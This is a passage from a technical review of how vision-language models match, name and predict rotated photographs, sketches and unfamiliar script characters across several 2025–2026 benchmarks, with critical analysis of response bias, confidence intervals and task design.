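Forced choice also changed the task. Option A includes the phrase "the same character", so a model could answer by comparing names, which would favour familiar letters. The matching answer is always option A in the published prompt, so a preference for the first option would raise recall and lower specificity, as happened on Omniglot. Swapping the options would show whether this was the cause.

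Gemini-2.5-Pro's answers barely changed with the wording. On Omniglot, its accuracy was 76.9% with the original wording, 75.5% with the balanced one and 73.3% with forced choice, and its d′ stayed between 2.2 and 2.4. Its recall of 51% to 55% and specificity of 99% show a strong bias towards answering "no" under every wording, although Qiu and colleagues interpret the stable results as a sign that the model has no response bias. The stability does rule out the original wording as the cause of the bias.

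A model's lean towards yes or no also varies with the question. *Represented but misread* (2026) found that the criterion in language models depends on both the model and the prompt. Rayeed and colleagues asked 18 open VLMs whether two photographs showed the same individual animal, and 17 of them leaned towards yes, more strongly as the pairs became harder. Their models included Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Qwen3-VL-8B and the 30B Qwen3-VL, which all lean heavily towards no on questions about rotation. Since only one of the 18 models did not lean towards yes on the animal question, at least two of these three lean in opposite directions on the two questions.

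### Showing the model examples first

A model might also answer no because the prompt doesn't make clear what counts as a rotated copy. Qiu and colleagues tried two ways of explaining this with examples. In the first, they put two labelled pairs before the question. One pair was a character from Angelic, another Omniglot script, and its rotated copy. The other was an Angelic character and a rotated Gujarati character. In the second, they showed two grids, each with one character at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees.

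The test covers six scripts, with only 24 to 47 matching pairs in each. Pooling the six gives 194 matching and 194 non-matching pairs. Each cell below shows recall, then specificity.

| Model | No examples | Two labelled pairs | Rotation grids |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 28%, 94% | 79%, 87% | 89%, 66% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 42%, 99% | 31%, 93% | 52%, 90% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 15%, 92% | 57%, 70% | 15%, 95% |
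| Qwen3-VL-30B | 1%, 100% | 70%, 78% | 81%, 40% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 1%, 100% | 22%, 99% | 65%, 74% |

The sixth model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, continued to reject almost everything.

Qiu and colleagues describe the stronger models as "over-eager" after seeing examples, and the grids did have that effect on GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-VL-30B. The two labelled pairs worked much better for GPT-5.2. Its recall rose by 52 points while its specificity fell by 7, so its accuracy went from 61% to 83% and its d′ from 0.9 to 1.9. The examples contained nothing about the characters in the test, so much of GPT-5.2's trouble with these pairs must have come from how it handled the question. (These pairs were unusually hard for it. Its recall without examples was 28%, compared with 70% over all 50 scripts in the main test, so the gain might be smaller elsewhere.)

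The labelled pairs lowered both recall and specificity for Gemini-2.5-Pro. Changing the prompt can therefore recover a good deal of performance in one model and reduce it in another. Even GPT-5.2 still got about one pair in six wrong.

### Unequal angles and white edges

The main comparison sets photographs rotated by 90, 180 and 270 degrees against characters rotated by 10 to 90. Qiu and colleagues repeated the PACS test with the smaller angles, which makes the comparison fairer:

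| Model | Photographs, large angles | Photographs, small angles | Sketches, large angles | Sketches, small angles | Omniglot, small angles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 99.5% | 98.9% | 92.3% | 95.6% | 75.6% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 92.7% | 94.7% | 86.5% | 90.3% | 76.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 77.7% | 83.7% | 57.3% | 73.1% | 54.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 64.6% | 82.1% | 52.8% | 76.0% | 56.6% |

The gap between photographs and Omniglot hardly changed for GPT-5.2 and widened for the others, from 8 points to 25 for Qwen3-VL-30B. Sketches and characters also seemed about equally hard for Qwen2.5-VL-32B in the main test, but with similar angles it scored 19 points higher on sketches.

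The photographs and characters may still not have been rotated by exactly the same angles. The percentages for the small-angle PACS test correspond to 2,200 matching pairs per style, or eleven rotations of each picture, but the description gives nine. If the extra two were 180 and 270 degrees, the photograph test was somewhat harder than the character test.

Rotating pictures by small angles brings back the white wedges that the main PACS test avoided. A model cannot use the wedges to find the right answer, because the second picture in a non-matching pair is rotated too. But they make the rotation obvious, which might make a model more likely to say yes. Recall on photographs rose for the two larger Qwen models, with no loss of specificity, but the smaller rotations alone could have caused this. Cutting every picture to a circle before rotating it would remove the wedges and show whether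 they contributed to the rise.

Scaling has a similar problem, since a shrunken photograph sits in a visible white frame and a shrunken character does not. But this can't explain the gap between scripts, because English letters have no visible frame either and all six models scored above 95% on them.

### Complexity, size and lookalike characters

The gap may be evidence about familiarity, because it probably doesn't arise just from unfamiliar characters being more intricate. A script's complexity correlates only weakly (−0.18) with Qwen2.5-VL-7B's scaling accuracy, accounting for about 3% of the variation between scripts. With only about 50 scripts, though, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from −0.4 to +0.1. The calculation also covers only one weak model and one task, and complexity might matter more for rotation or for GPT-5.2.

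Size is a more serious objection, because an Omniglot character shrunk to a tenth of its size has very few pixels left. Qiu and colleagues give no pixel sizes for the printed letters on SERGE's page. If the letters started out larger than the Omniglot characters, they would have kept more detail at the same scale, and part of their advantage would come from resolution.

Lost detail does not fully explain the two Qwen2.5 models' deficit on Omniglot, because the deficit persists at nine tenths of full size. The closed models' results are not broken down by scale, but GPT-5.2 missed 34% of the shrunken Omniglot characters. A quarter of the pairs were at the smallest size, so even if GPT-5.2 missed all of those, it must also have missed about 12% of the rest.

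Gemini-2.5-Pro's recall was 75.01%, almost exactly what it would have scored by matching every character at the three larger sizes and none at the smallest. This may be a coincidence, but resolution alone could explain all of the model's missed matches. A breakdown of recall by size would show whether it does.

In a few scripts, some characters are rotated copies of others. Inuktitut writes *pi*, *pu* and *pa* with the same shape, and the direction it points gives the vowel. If a non-matching pair shows *pi* and a *pu* rotated to point the same way, "yes" is a reasonable answer but is marked wrong. Only three of Omniglot's 50 scripts are of this kind, and most random pairs within them have different shapes, so this could account for very little of GPT-5.2's 19% false-yes rate.

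### Results that go against the trend

Several models had higher rotation accuracy on Omniglot than on printed English, which is a problem for the claim that unfamiliar characters are harder. Most of these reversals disappear when d′ replaces accuracy:

| Model | Times New Roman accuracy | Omniglot accuracy | Times New Roman d′ | Omniglot d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 74.3% | 75.6% | 1.7 | 1.4 |
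| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 52.7% | 54.2% | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 58.0% | 64.8% | 2.1 | 1.0 |
| Molmo2-8B | 51.6% | 69.1% | 0.4 | 1.6 |

InternVL3.5-8B was less accurate on printed letters than on Omniglot because it answered yes even more often on the printed letters. Qwen3-VL-8B also scored slightly higher on Omniglot, but it answered yes to only one pair of printed letters, so a d′ for that set would mean little.

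Molmo2-8B is a real exception, since its sensitivity was also much higher on Omniglot. Gemini-2.5-Pro's sensitivity, like its score, was lower on handwritten English, with a d′ of 2.2 compared with 2.4 on Omniglot, but this is a small difference for a set of 52 letters.

The strangest result is still that Qwen2.5-VL-7B accepted only 7% of identical photographs as the same, compared with 84.5% of identical sketches. The wording of the question may be one reason. The only wording that Qiu and colleagues give for the identity test is "Are these the same characters?" If they also used it for the PACS pictures, the question makes little sense for two photographs of a house, and a weak model might well say no. It suits cartoons better, and the model accepted about half of the identical cartoons. Asking "Are these the same picture?" instead would be an easy check. Until someone tries that, the result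 is better evidence that the model is sensitive to wording than that it has trouble with photographs.

### Whether the confidence intervals are too narrow

The 95% confidence intervals that Qiu and colleagues report are about as wide as they would be if the nine rotations of each character were independent tests. Qwen2.5-VL-32B's results on handwritten English suggest that the rotations were not independent. Its recall of 26.92% equals 14 out of 52, and its specificity of 98.08% equals 51 out of 52. Both figures would result if the model gave the same answer at all nine angles for every letter, in which case the nine answers would carry no more information than one.

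A cautious approach is to count each character once. This widens Gemini-2.5-Pro's interval on Times New Roman from 87–91% to about 84–95%, and its one-point-wide interval on Omniglot to about 76–78%. The two intervals still do not overlap, so the model's higher accuracy on printed letters is secure. GPT-5.2's interval on Times New Roman becomes about 67–82%, which is too wide to tell whether it was more or less accurate there than on Omniglot.

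These intervals also don't account for variation between runs of the test. With the same question and the same handwritten letters, Qwen2.5-VL-32B had a specificity of 98.1% in the main test and 90.4% in the comparison of wordings, and its d′ fell from 1.4 to 0.8. Different non-matching pairs could explain this, since a different verdict on four of the 52 pairs would be enough. Resampling whole characters, with all their angles together, and drawing several sets of non-matching pairs would give more realistic intervals for the English letters.

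## Matching, naming and predicting a rotation are different tasks

In Qiu and colleagues' matching test, Gemini-2.5-Pro accepted 85% of the rotated photographs as matches and made no false matches. When other researchers showed the model a single photograph lying on its side and asked how far the photograph had been turned, it was right less than half the time. Both tests used content-rich pictures and quarter turns, so much of the difference in results must come from what the model was asked to do.

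Researchers have asked VLMs four kinds of question about rotation:

| Task | What the model sees | Typical question |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | One turned picture | What does this show? |
| Matching | Two pictures | Is one a rotated copy of the other? |
| Naming the angle | One turned picture, or an original and its copy | How far has it turned? |
| Predicting | Only the original | What would you see if it were upside down? |

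Invariance to rotation helps a model read, but a completely invariant model could not tell the angle of a picture. Naming the angle of a single picture also requires knowing which way up its content normally goes, so the task makes no sense for an unfamiliar character. Predicting a rotation requires the model to work out a view it has not been shown.

Success at one task is therefore weak evidence of success at the others. Models can fail even at describing what a rotated photograph shows. *Bias Detection and Rotation-Robustness Mitigation in Vision-Language Models and Generative Image Models* (2026) reports that Gemma-3 described the person in one portrait as a young man when the image was upright and as a woman after a 90-degree turn, although the test used very few pictures.

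### Naming the angle of a photograph

*RotBench* (Niu, Cho and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can tell which way up a photograph is. Sideways photographs are common because many phones store portrait shots that way, with a tag for turning them upright, and *Which Way Is Up?* (2026) found that most of the image loaders it examined ignore the tag.

The benchmark has a set of 300 photographs and a harder set of 50, half of which also appear in the larger set. Niu and colleagues cropped every picture to a square, so that its shape gave nothing away, and turned it counter-clockwise by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees. The model saw one picture and chose among the four angles. These are the results on the harder set, without step-by-step reasoning:

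| | 0° | 90° | 180° | 270° | 90° and 270° added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 99% | 99% | 99% | 97% | 196 |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 41% | 81% | 59% | 100 |
| o3 | 100% | 45% | 70% | 48% | 93 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 100% | 50% | 72% | 40% | 90 |
| GPT-4o | 87% | 65% | 85% | 21% | 86 |
| GPT-4.1 | 95% | 63% | 85% | 19% | 82 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 95% | 57% | 3% | 15% | 72 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 100% | 23% | 50% | 47% | 70 |
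| Claude Opus 4.1 | 96% | 38% | 48% | 30% | 68 |

Newer models have overtaken all of these. The human score comes from three evaluators, one of them an author. Niu and colleagues had dropped two pictures that at least two of the evaluators got wrong. Dropping them raises the human score slightly but can't explain a gap this large.

Nearly every model recognised upright photographs, and the stronger ones usually recognised upside-down ones. (Two weaker models show why the first column means little by itself. Molmo-7B-O scored 100% on upright photographs and 0% on the rest, as it would by always answering "0". Llama-3.2-11B recognised only 28% of upright photographs in the larger set.)

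The last column tests whether a model can tell the two sideways positions apart. Suppose it can't, and answers "90" with probability $p$ and "270" with probability $q$ whichever way the picture lies. Its two scores then add up to

$$p + q \le 1$$

or at most 100 in the table. No model exceeded that. GPT-5's 41% and 59% are what it would score if it recognised every sideways photograph as sideways and then guessed the direction.

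A model could also have a low total because it mistook sideways pictures for upright or upside-down ones. Niu and colleagues therefore asked models whether a sideways photograph had turned clockwise or counter-clockwise. GPT-4o was right on 248 of 300 counter-clockwise turns but only 41 of 300 clockwise ones. Qwen2.5-VL-7B was right on 270 counter-clockwise turns and 23 clockwise ones. Both overall scores are just under 50%, so both models favoured "counter-clockwise" and could not tell the directions apart.

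GPT-5 did much better, with 78 right out of 100. Niu and colleagues attribute the difference between this result and its four-way answers to its confusing sideways photographs with upright and upside-down ones. Their finding that no model reliably separates 90 from 270 degrees holds for the four-way question, but GPT-5 could tell the two apart to some extent when asked differently.

Some errors may come from naming the rotation rather than seeing it. In one published answer, GPT-4o correctly said that the sky was on the right in a photograph rotated 90 degrees clockwise, but then wrongly said that a counter-clockwise rotation would put it there. One answer can't establish a general cause, but asking models which side the sky is on would test whether they see the direction without requiring them to name it.

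VLMs struggle with rotation in RotBench even though its photographs are full of people, furniture and buildings that they can name, so sparse content can't be the only reason for the difficulty. Naming the objects doesn't help models identify the rotation, since a man lying on his left side and a man lying on his right side are both "a man".

### Voting, grids and further training

Models that recognise upright pictures can use that ability to work out other orientations. Niu and colleagues' voting method turns the picture by a further 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, asks about each copy separately and subtracts the extra turn from each answer. The most common result wins. Here is how it works for a photograph at 270 degrees and a model that calls every sideways picture "90":

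| Extra turn | Actual position | Model's answer | Answer minus extra turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 270° | 90° | 90° |
| 90° | 0° | 0° | 270° |
| 180° | 90° | 90° | 270° |
| 270° | 180° | 180° | 270° |

Three of the four votes are right, although the model can't tell the sideways positions apart. With voting, GPT-4o scored between 80% and 88% at every angle, and its average rose from about 65% to 85%. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which rarely recognised upside-down photographs, reached only 52% to 56%. The method needs four calls per picture and works only if the possible angles are known in advance.

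Gemini-2.5-Pro could do something similar in one call. Niu and colleagues gave it a grid of the four copies and told it to find one whose orientation it was sure of, then work out the original image's rotation from that copy. Its scores at 90 and 270 degrees rose to 71% and 74%, a total of 145. Adding captions, depth maps or object outlines gave no consistent improvement. The grids that Qiu and colleagues tried with unfamiliar scripts served only as examples of rotation.

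Niu and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 1,000 photographs from another collection. Its accuracy on upside-down pictures in the larger set rose from 5% to about 80%. At 90 and 270 degrees, accuracy fluctuated, with each gain at one angle matched by a loss at the other. The model had apparently learned to recognise upside-down photographs but not to tell the two sideways positions apart.

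Guo, Zhou and colleagues (2025) used a different kind of training in *SSL4RL*. They showed Qwen2.5-VL-3B both the original and the turned picture and rewarded it for naming the angle. It started at about 20% correct, below the 25% expected from guessing, and levelled off at a reward of about 0.8. This doesn't settle whether a small model can learn the direction of a rotation, because a model that recognised 0 and 180 degrees and guessed between the other two angles would already earn 0.75.

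### Naming the angle between two pictures

Niu and colleagues suggest that the encoder may not pass on enough information about direction. Gopinath, Krishnaswamy and Draper (2026) dispute this explanation in *Why MLLMs Struggle to Determine Object Orientations*. They showed LLaVA-OneVision and Qwen2.5-VL-7B a photograph and a rotated copy, and asked how far the copy had been rotated. Both models did badly, but linear formulas fitted to the encoders' output estimated the angle with an average error under 3 degrees.

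That precision was measured on an easy test. Gopinath and colleagues fitted a separate formula to each photograph, using 80% of its rotations for training and the rest for testing. The rotations were one degree apart, so a test picture usually had a near-identical neighbour in the training set. The result shows that the encoder's numbers change in an orderly way as one picture turns, but not that a single formula would work on new pictures, as Qiu and colleagues' angle probe did on new scripts. The 180 rotations of each photograph also covered only half a circle, so they can't show whether Qwen2.5-VL-7B's encoder separates 90 from 270 degrees.

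Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Rotated, but How Far?*, compared several tasks on one set of pictures. They used photographs of 73 products on a turntable, so the objects turned about a vertical axis, which brings new sides into view. GPT-5.4 is the most recent OpenAI model they tested:

| Task | GPT-5.4 | Qwen3-VL-8B | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the object turned? | 97.9% | 99.6% | 100% |
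| Was the turn small, medium or large? | 53.1% | 40.7% | 88.9% |
| Choose the exact angle | 34.6% | 24.7% | 56.5% |
| Choose the view after a stated turn | 37.5% | 32.8% | 87.2% |

Guessing would score 33% on the second task and 11% on the third. So the same models could be nearly perfect or little better than chance on the same products, depending on the task.

Qwen3-VL-8B's 99.6% is compatible with its result in Qiu and colleagues' test, where it rejected almost every rotated copy of a photograph. A model can answer that an object has turned by detecting any difference between the two views, but to accept a rotated copy, it has to match the two images despite that difference.

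Wang, Cai and colleagues asked three small open models to choose a rotation's exact angle from nine options. Between 92% and 99.6% of the models' answers were 0, 90 or 180 degrees. This preference remained when the researchers removed the pictures, so it comes largely from the language side. They also trained linear probes on the numbers from which each model produces its answer. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, the probes beat the models' own answers by 17 to 19 points when judging whether the rotation was small, medium or large, but by less than 2 points when choosing the exact angle. These models did not use rough information they had about the rotation, while precise information was mostly missing or hard to extract.

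GPT-5.2 matched rotated photographs almost perfectly in Qiu and colleagues' study, but it too had trouble describing a turn. *Limits of Spatial Imagery Reasoning in Frontier LLM Models* (2026) reports that when the model was shown pairs of views of an object 15 degrees apart, it named the direction and angle correctly in only one condition. It described turns within the picture plane as "right" or "up". The test was tiny, so it illustrates the difference between matching and naming but doesn't measure it.

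### Predicting the turned view

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested prediction in *Readable Yet Unpredictable* with a benchmark called RotOutBench. Its main part has 342 strings, each one to five characters long and made from a set of six characters. The published examples use b, d, p, q, 6 and 9, each of which becomes another member of the set when turned upside down. To predict how a string looks upside down, a model has to reverse the order of the characters and replace each one, so "6b" becomes "q9".

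They showed nine small open models each string and its turned version, and asked them to read both. They then showed only the original and asked what it would say after a 180-degree turn. Six models read both versions more than 90% of the time:

| Model | Read original | Read turned version | Predict from picture | Predict from text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCPM-V-4.5 | 95.3% | 96.5% | 6.1% | 3.2% |
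| Qwen3.5-VL-9B | 96.2% | 96.2% | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 93.3% | 94.7% | 2.0% | 0.9% |
| Kimi-VL-A3B | 98.8% | 99.1% | 2.0% | not tested |
| MiniCPM-V-2.6 | 98.0% | 97.7% | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 99.4% | 99.4% | 0.3% | 1.2% |

Even these prediction scores may overstate the models' ability. The benchmark includes all 36 two-character strings, and six of them, such as "69", read the same upside down. A model that copied each string as shown would get at least those six right, for a score of 1.8%. Only MiniCPM-V-4.5, with 21 correct answers, clearly scored higher.

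The reading scores show that the models could recognise both the starting string and the correct answer, so trouble reading them doesn't explain the failed predictions. The scores don't show that the models can read upside-down text, because the characters used still form ordinary upright text when turned upside down. For example, "6b" becomes "q9".

Rewording the question hardly helped. One version told the models to reverse the order and turn each character, but the best score was still 3.2%. In the published examples, several models answered "b6" for "6b", reversing the order but leaving the characters as they were.

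The last column of the table gives the results when Wang, Liu and colleagues typed the strings into the prompt instead of showing a picture. The models did no better. Gemma3-4B, which read only 24% of the strings in pictures, read all of them as text but still predicted just 1.2% correctly. The vision encoder played no part in these failures, so it can't be the only source of trouble with rotation. But the text task still requires visual knowledge, because the model has to know that an upside-down b looks like a q.

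Larger models may well do better at prediction without images. *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* (2026) tested how well models track a changing viewpoint from text alone, and found that accuracy rose from 38% for Qwen2.5-VL-3B to 60% for the 32B version. *Hyperphantasia* (2025) reports that OpenAI's o4-mini could solve a puzzle that involves joining dots to form digits from a written description alone. The near-zero scores on RotOutBench therefore apply to small open models on one task.

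### Pictures with two meanings

RotOutBench also has 68 pictures, including illustrations and icons, that show something different when upside down. The nine models correctly described the original in 56% to 75% of cases and the upside-down picture in 41% to 59%, but correctly predicted the upside-down view in only 9% to 26%. This set is small and scored by matching keywords in free-text answers, but it shows the same gap between reading and predicting with richer pictures.

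Wang, Liu and colleagues then showed the models four pictures and asked which one matched the original after a 180-degree turn. Scores ranged from 18% to 26%, and guessing would give 25%, so content-rich pictures did not make matching easy for these small models. The models had to pick an option, so a tendency to answer "no" can't explain the result. Four of the nine, including Qwen3-VL-8B, scored exactly 25%, which would happen if they always gave the same letter and the correct answers were evenly spread.

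### What happens inside one model

To see where prediction fails, Wang, Liu and colleagues examined the internal state of Qwen3.5-VL-9B just before it answered. They compared its state when predicting a turned string with its state in three other conditions. The state was most similar when the model saw the turned string and the question also mentioned rotation, and less similar during text-only prediction.

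They then used the logit lens to check whether the original or the rotated string scored higher, and found that the original did in the late layers. They conclude that the model partly forms the rotated view but falls back on the string it was given.

That would fit the view that the information is present but unused, though the similarity measurement is weak evidence for it. The two most similar conditions both included a picture and wording about rotation, which could make their states similar regardless of the string. Comparing the prediction state with the states for other turned strings would show whether it contained any information about the correct one. The late layers' preference for the original string is a firmer result, but it only describes how the wrong answer emerges.

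### A monkey behind a card

In *Egocentric Bias in Vision-Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) set a similar task in a scene. A photograph shows a card with characters such as "81" standing upright on a floor, with a toy monkey behind it. The model has to choose from four options what the monkey sees. The paper counts the string after a 180-degree turn, "18", as correct. The 103 models tested averaged 9%, well below the 25% expected from guessing. In 76% of their answers, they chose the string as it appears in the photograph.

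The researchers interpret this as egocentric bias, meaning that the models answer from their own viewpoint. But the answer key doesn't fit the scene. A monkey behind an upright card would see the card's blank back, or a mirror image if the ink showed through. It would see the characters upside down only if the card lay flat between it and the camera. The models' answers were also wrong, but the low score doesn't show how well they rotate characters.

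A control test avoids the problem by asking 24 of the models about rotating the same characters, without the monkey's viewpoint. They averaged 26.1%, barely above chance, even though digits and Latin letters are familiar characters. Two of the larger models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and InternVL2.5-38B, scored about 50%, but familiar names were evidently not enough for most of the models.

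## Whether newer models, training data and image tools close the gap

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published SERGE or RotBench scores for GPT-6, Claude Fable 5, Gemini 4 or any later model, so we don't know how large the gap between photographs and unfamiliar characters is in today's strongest VLMs. The new models do much better on broader tests of related vision skills, but they still have trouble with outlines and orientation.

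### GPT-6 Astra on broad vision tests

Rasheed, Kurpath and colleagues (2026), in *Hard Vision, Easy Vision*, compared OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with five other VLMs on 55 benchmarks, which they grouped into 34 capabilities. They used the strongest suitable reasoning setting for each model. Three of the capabilities are close to what SERGE requires:

| Capability | GPT-6 Astra | Qwen3.8-Max | Fable 5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | People |
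|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2D spatial reasoning | 96.0 | 89.1 | 79.3 | 84.2 | 95.8 |
| 3D and multiview reasoning | 89.6 | 77.0 | 75.2 | 66.8 | 94.1 |
| Fine-grained discrimination | 86.1 | 75.6 | 70.0 | 69.5 | 96.5 |

GPT-6 Astra did as well as people on 2D spatial reasoning, while the other models were at least 6 points behind. On fine-grained discrimination, it was still 10 points behind people. The discrimination score may be more relevant, because two Glagolitic letters can differ by a single small stroke.

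Neither SERGE nor RotBench is among the 55 benchmarks. The published list also doesn't show which benchmarks went into which score. One of them, BabyVision, has questions on both fine-grained discrimination and spatial perception, so it could have contributed to either. It is unclear whether any of these scores covers rotated sketches or characters, and the 96.0 is therefore only weak evidence that the gap has closed. (The human scores come from the benchmarks' own reports, where those exist, so people may have answered only some of the questions.)

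GPT-6 Astra needed a lot of reasoning to reach its 2D score. Rasheed and colleagues found that its 2D performance rose with reasoning effort, and that across their tests the highest settings cost up to 13 times as much as the lowest. Qiu and colleagues don't state how much GPT-5.2 reasoned, so some of the apparent progress since that model could come from longer reasoning.

### Contours and orientation in HumanSightBench

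The same model looks much weaker on questions that researchers chose because they are hard for models. In *HumanSightBench*, Su, Lin and colleagues (2026) started with visual questions that three people had each answered correctly, then removed those that models already handled well, leaving 2,876 questions. They gave each of eight models three attempts at every question and counted a question as solved if any attempt was right. The table shows the percentage solved by four of the models.

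| Ability | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Qwen3.8-Max | Qwen3-VL-235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising contours | 24.6 | 68.9 | 54.1 | 24.6 |
| Relative orientation and change of viewpoint | 23.1 | 56.5 | 56.5 | 18.5 |
| Mirror images | 50.0 | 79.7 | 78.1 | 39.1 |
| Recognising shapes | 61.9 | 89.9 | 84.2 | 38.1 |
| Reading less common languages | 43.0 | 58.3 | 60.0 | 41.3 |

GPT-6 Astra solved nearly three times as many contour questions as GPT-5.6 Sol. If GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the models used to screen the questions, its scores would be artificially low and the improvement would look bigger than it is. The contour results also come from only 61 questions, so GPT-6 Astra's true rate on questions like these could be anywhere from about 56% to 79%.

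The orientation score of 56.5% is compatible with the 96.0 on 2D spatial reasoning, because removing easy questions lowers every model's score and allowing three attempts raises it. HumanSightBench therefore shows that GPT-6 Astra still fails some visual questions that people find easy, but it doesn't measure how often the model would fail in ordinary use.

None of its 21 ability groups separately tests matching a shape to a rotated copy. The language questions test reading, and a less common language may well use a familiar script.

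Two of the published errors resemble problems seen in older models. In all three attempts, GPT-6 Astra read the speech-bubble text "cirto" as "Grito", Spanish for "shout". A model that relies on names could make this mistake, because the expected word replaces the letters on the page. In a second picture, zigzag stripes hid a panda, and the model answered "cat" twice and "tiger" once. Su and colleagues suggest that the models picked up local cues, such as the shape of the ears, but missed the overall silhouette. They chose these examples from errors that several models shared, and caution that the examples do not show how common such errors are.

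### Changes of layout in realistic scenes

*WOVEN* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models reason about changes in a scene. A model might see a kitchen, read that someone moves an object, and choose the picture that shows the result. It might also see the scene before and after the change and choose the action that caused it. A video generator produced the scenes, which are realistic and full of nameable objects. GPT-5.4 scored highest of the 38 models, at 65.8%, while people scored 92.3%. The study did not include GPT-6.

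In one test, Fan and colleagues changed either the layout or the appearance of the starting scene but kept the action and the question the same. Guessing would score 25%.

| | Layout changed | Appearance changed |
|---|---|---|
| People | 97.3% | 98.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 62.7% | 95.5% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 59.0% | 95.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 38.5% | 83.0% |
| Intern-S1-Pro | 33.3% | 79.2% |

All four models did far worse when the layout changed, even though they could presumably name most of the objects. This agrees with RotBench, where models confused the two sideways positions even when the content was familiar. But these figures combine all layout changes, so they don't isolate the effect of rotation.

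The weakness is partly due to training. Fan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B on 22,728 questions of this kind, and its accuracy rose from 26.4% to 89.3%. It did almost as well (88.2%) on restaurants and beaches, which the training had left out. But when the starting scene had a different layout, training raised accuracy only from 22.6% to 35.0%, so much of what the model had learned evidently did not carry over to new layouts.

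They also trained the model on smaller sets of about 2,000 questions each. Training on questions about the causes and effects of camera motion, which seem the closest to rotating a picture, raised accuracy on changed layouts by only 0.9 points. Similar questions about moving through a scene raised it by 16.0 points. Across 26 other benchmarks, two training sets tended to help with the same tasks if they required the same kind of reasoning, such as predicting an outcome, whereas showing the same kind of action made no such difference.

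This suggests that adding tilted pictures to the training data may help little with rotated characters unless the model is also trained to compare the pictures. The WOVEN training never improved scores on the static perception benchmarks, and it is unclear whether matching a character to its rotated copy is more like the tasks in those benchmarks or more like reasoning about change.

### Model size in the Qwen family

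The largest Qwen model that Qiu and colleagues tested, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, was still a long way behind the closed models on rotated characters. These results come from their supplementary run, which covered more sizes than the main test:

| Model | Recall, Times New Roman | Recall, handwritten English | Recall, Omniglot | Specificity, Omniglot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 1.9% | 3.9% | 2.0% | 99.5% |
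| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 8.3% | 26.9% | 13.7% | 94.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 4.8% | 14.4% | 18.5% | 96.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 0.6% | 0.0% | 0.5% | 100.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.4% | 0.0% | 2.0% | 100.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 34.2% | 12.9% | 13.3% | 99.8% |

On Omniglot, the 72B model had higher recall and specificity than the 32B model, so it was better at telling matching pairs from non-matching ones. Accuracy rose from 54.2% to 57.5%, a small gain for a model more than twice the size. On both sets of English letters, the 72B model recognised fewer rotated copies than the 32B model.

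Size made a much bigger difference with photographs. When Qiu and colleagues rotated photographs by 10 to 90 degrees, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 57.4% and the 32B version 83.7%. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 52.1% and the 30B version 82.1%. On Omniglot, the larger model in each pair gained only 3 to 6 points over the smaller one. The gap between photographs and characters therefore grew with size, from 7 points to 30 for Qwen2.5-VL and from 1 point to about 25 for Qwen3-VL. The small models had almost no gap because they rejected nearly every match, whatever the picture showed. (Qiu and colleagues did not report results on photographs for the 72B model.)

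Qwen3-VL-30B and Qwen2.5-VL-32B recognised almost the same share of rotated Omniglot characters, but the newer model wrongly accepted 0.2% of non-matching pairs, compared with 5.3% for the older one. Something other than size made this difference, but it is unclear whether it was the training data, the design or both.

A large model can also be weak on shape. On HumanSightBench, Qwen3-VL-235B solved only a quarter of the contour questions in three attempts, although it has nearly eight times as many parameters as Qwen3-VL-30B.

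### Training on more sketches

If VLMs do badly on sketches because they have seen few of them, more sketch data should help. Gupta, Karuppasamy and colleagues (2026) tested this on a large scale in *O3SLM*. There are too few hand-drawn sketches to cover every kind of object, so they made their own from photographs. One program cut an object out of its background, a neural network turned it into a line drawing, and edge detection sharpened the result. They used these and human-drawn sketches to train LLaVA-1.5, an older open model, on about 600,000 examples that linked a sketch, a photograph and a description. They used another 215,000 examples to train it on specific tasks.

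The new model, O3SLM, was much better than LLaVA-1.5 at using a sketch to find things in photographs. These are the results for the 7B version:

| Task | LLaVA-1.5-7B | O3SLM-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Top retrieved photograph shows the sketched kind of object | 11.0% | 65.0% |
| Counting the sketched object, photographs mostly of one kind of object | 16.0% | 43.5% |
| Counting the sketched object, photographs of several kinds | 12.1% | 31.3% |
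| Locating the sketched object, Sketchy drawings | 3.5% | 19.4% |

It also beat GPT-4o, which scored 33.6% and 16.4% on the two counting tests. The improvement carried over to TU-Berlin, a collection of human sketches not used in training. A larger version with 13 billion parameters scored 55.0% at retrieval, lower than the 7B version.

Gupta and colleagues did not test rotation or scaling, and their training could even encourage name matching. In the retrieval test, a photograph counts as correct if it shows the same kind of object as the sketch, even if the shape or pose differs.

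Qiu and colleagues' training on sketch descriptions provides better evidence that sketch data helps with rotation. But neither they nor Shahgir and colleagues, who trained models to match squiggles, report testing a trained model on rotated characters from unfamiliar scripts.

A more direct approach would be to generate characters from invented scripts, rotate and resize them, and train a model to match them. The non-matching pairs should include characters that differ by one stroke, so that the model has to compare details. Testing on scripts absent from training would show whether it had learned to compare shapes or had just memorised more characters. Such training may not work, since fine-tuning on rotated photographs in RotBench did not teach Qwen2.5-VL-7B to tell the two sideways positions apart.

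### Letting a model rotate or enlarge the picture

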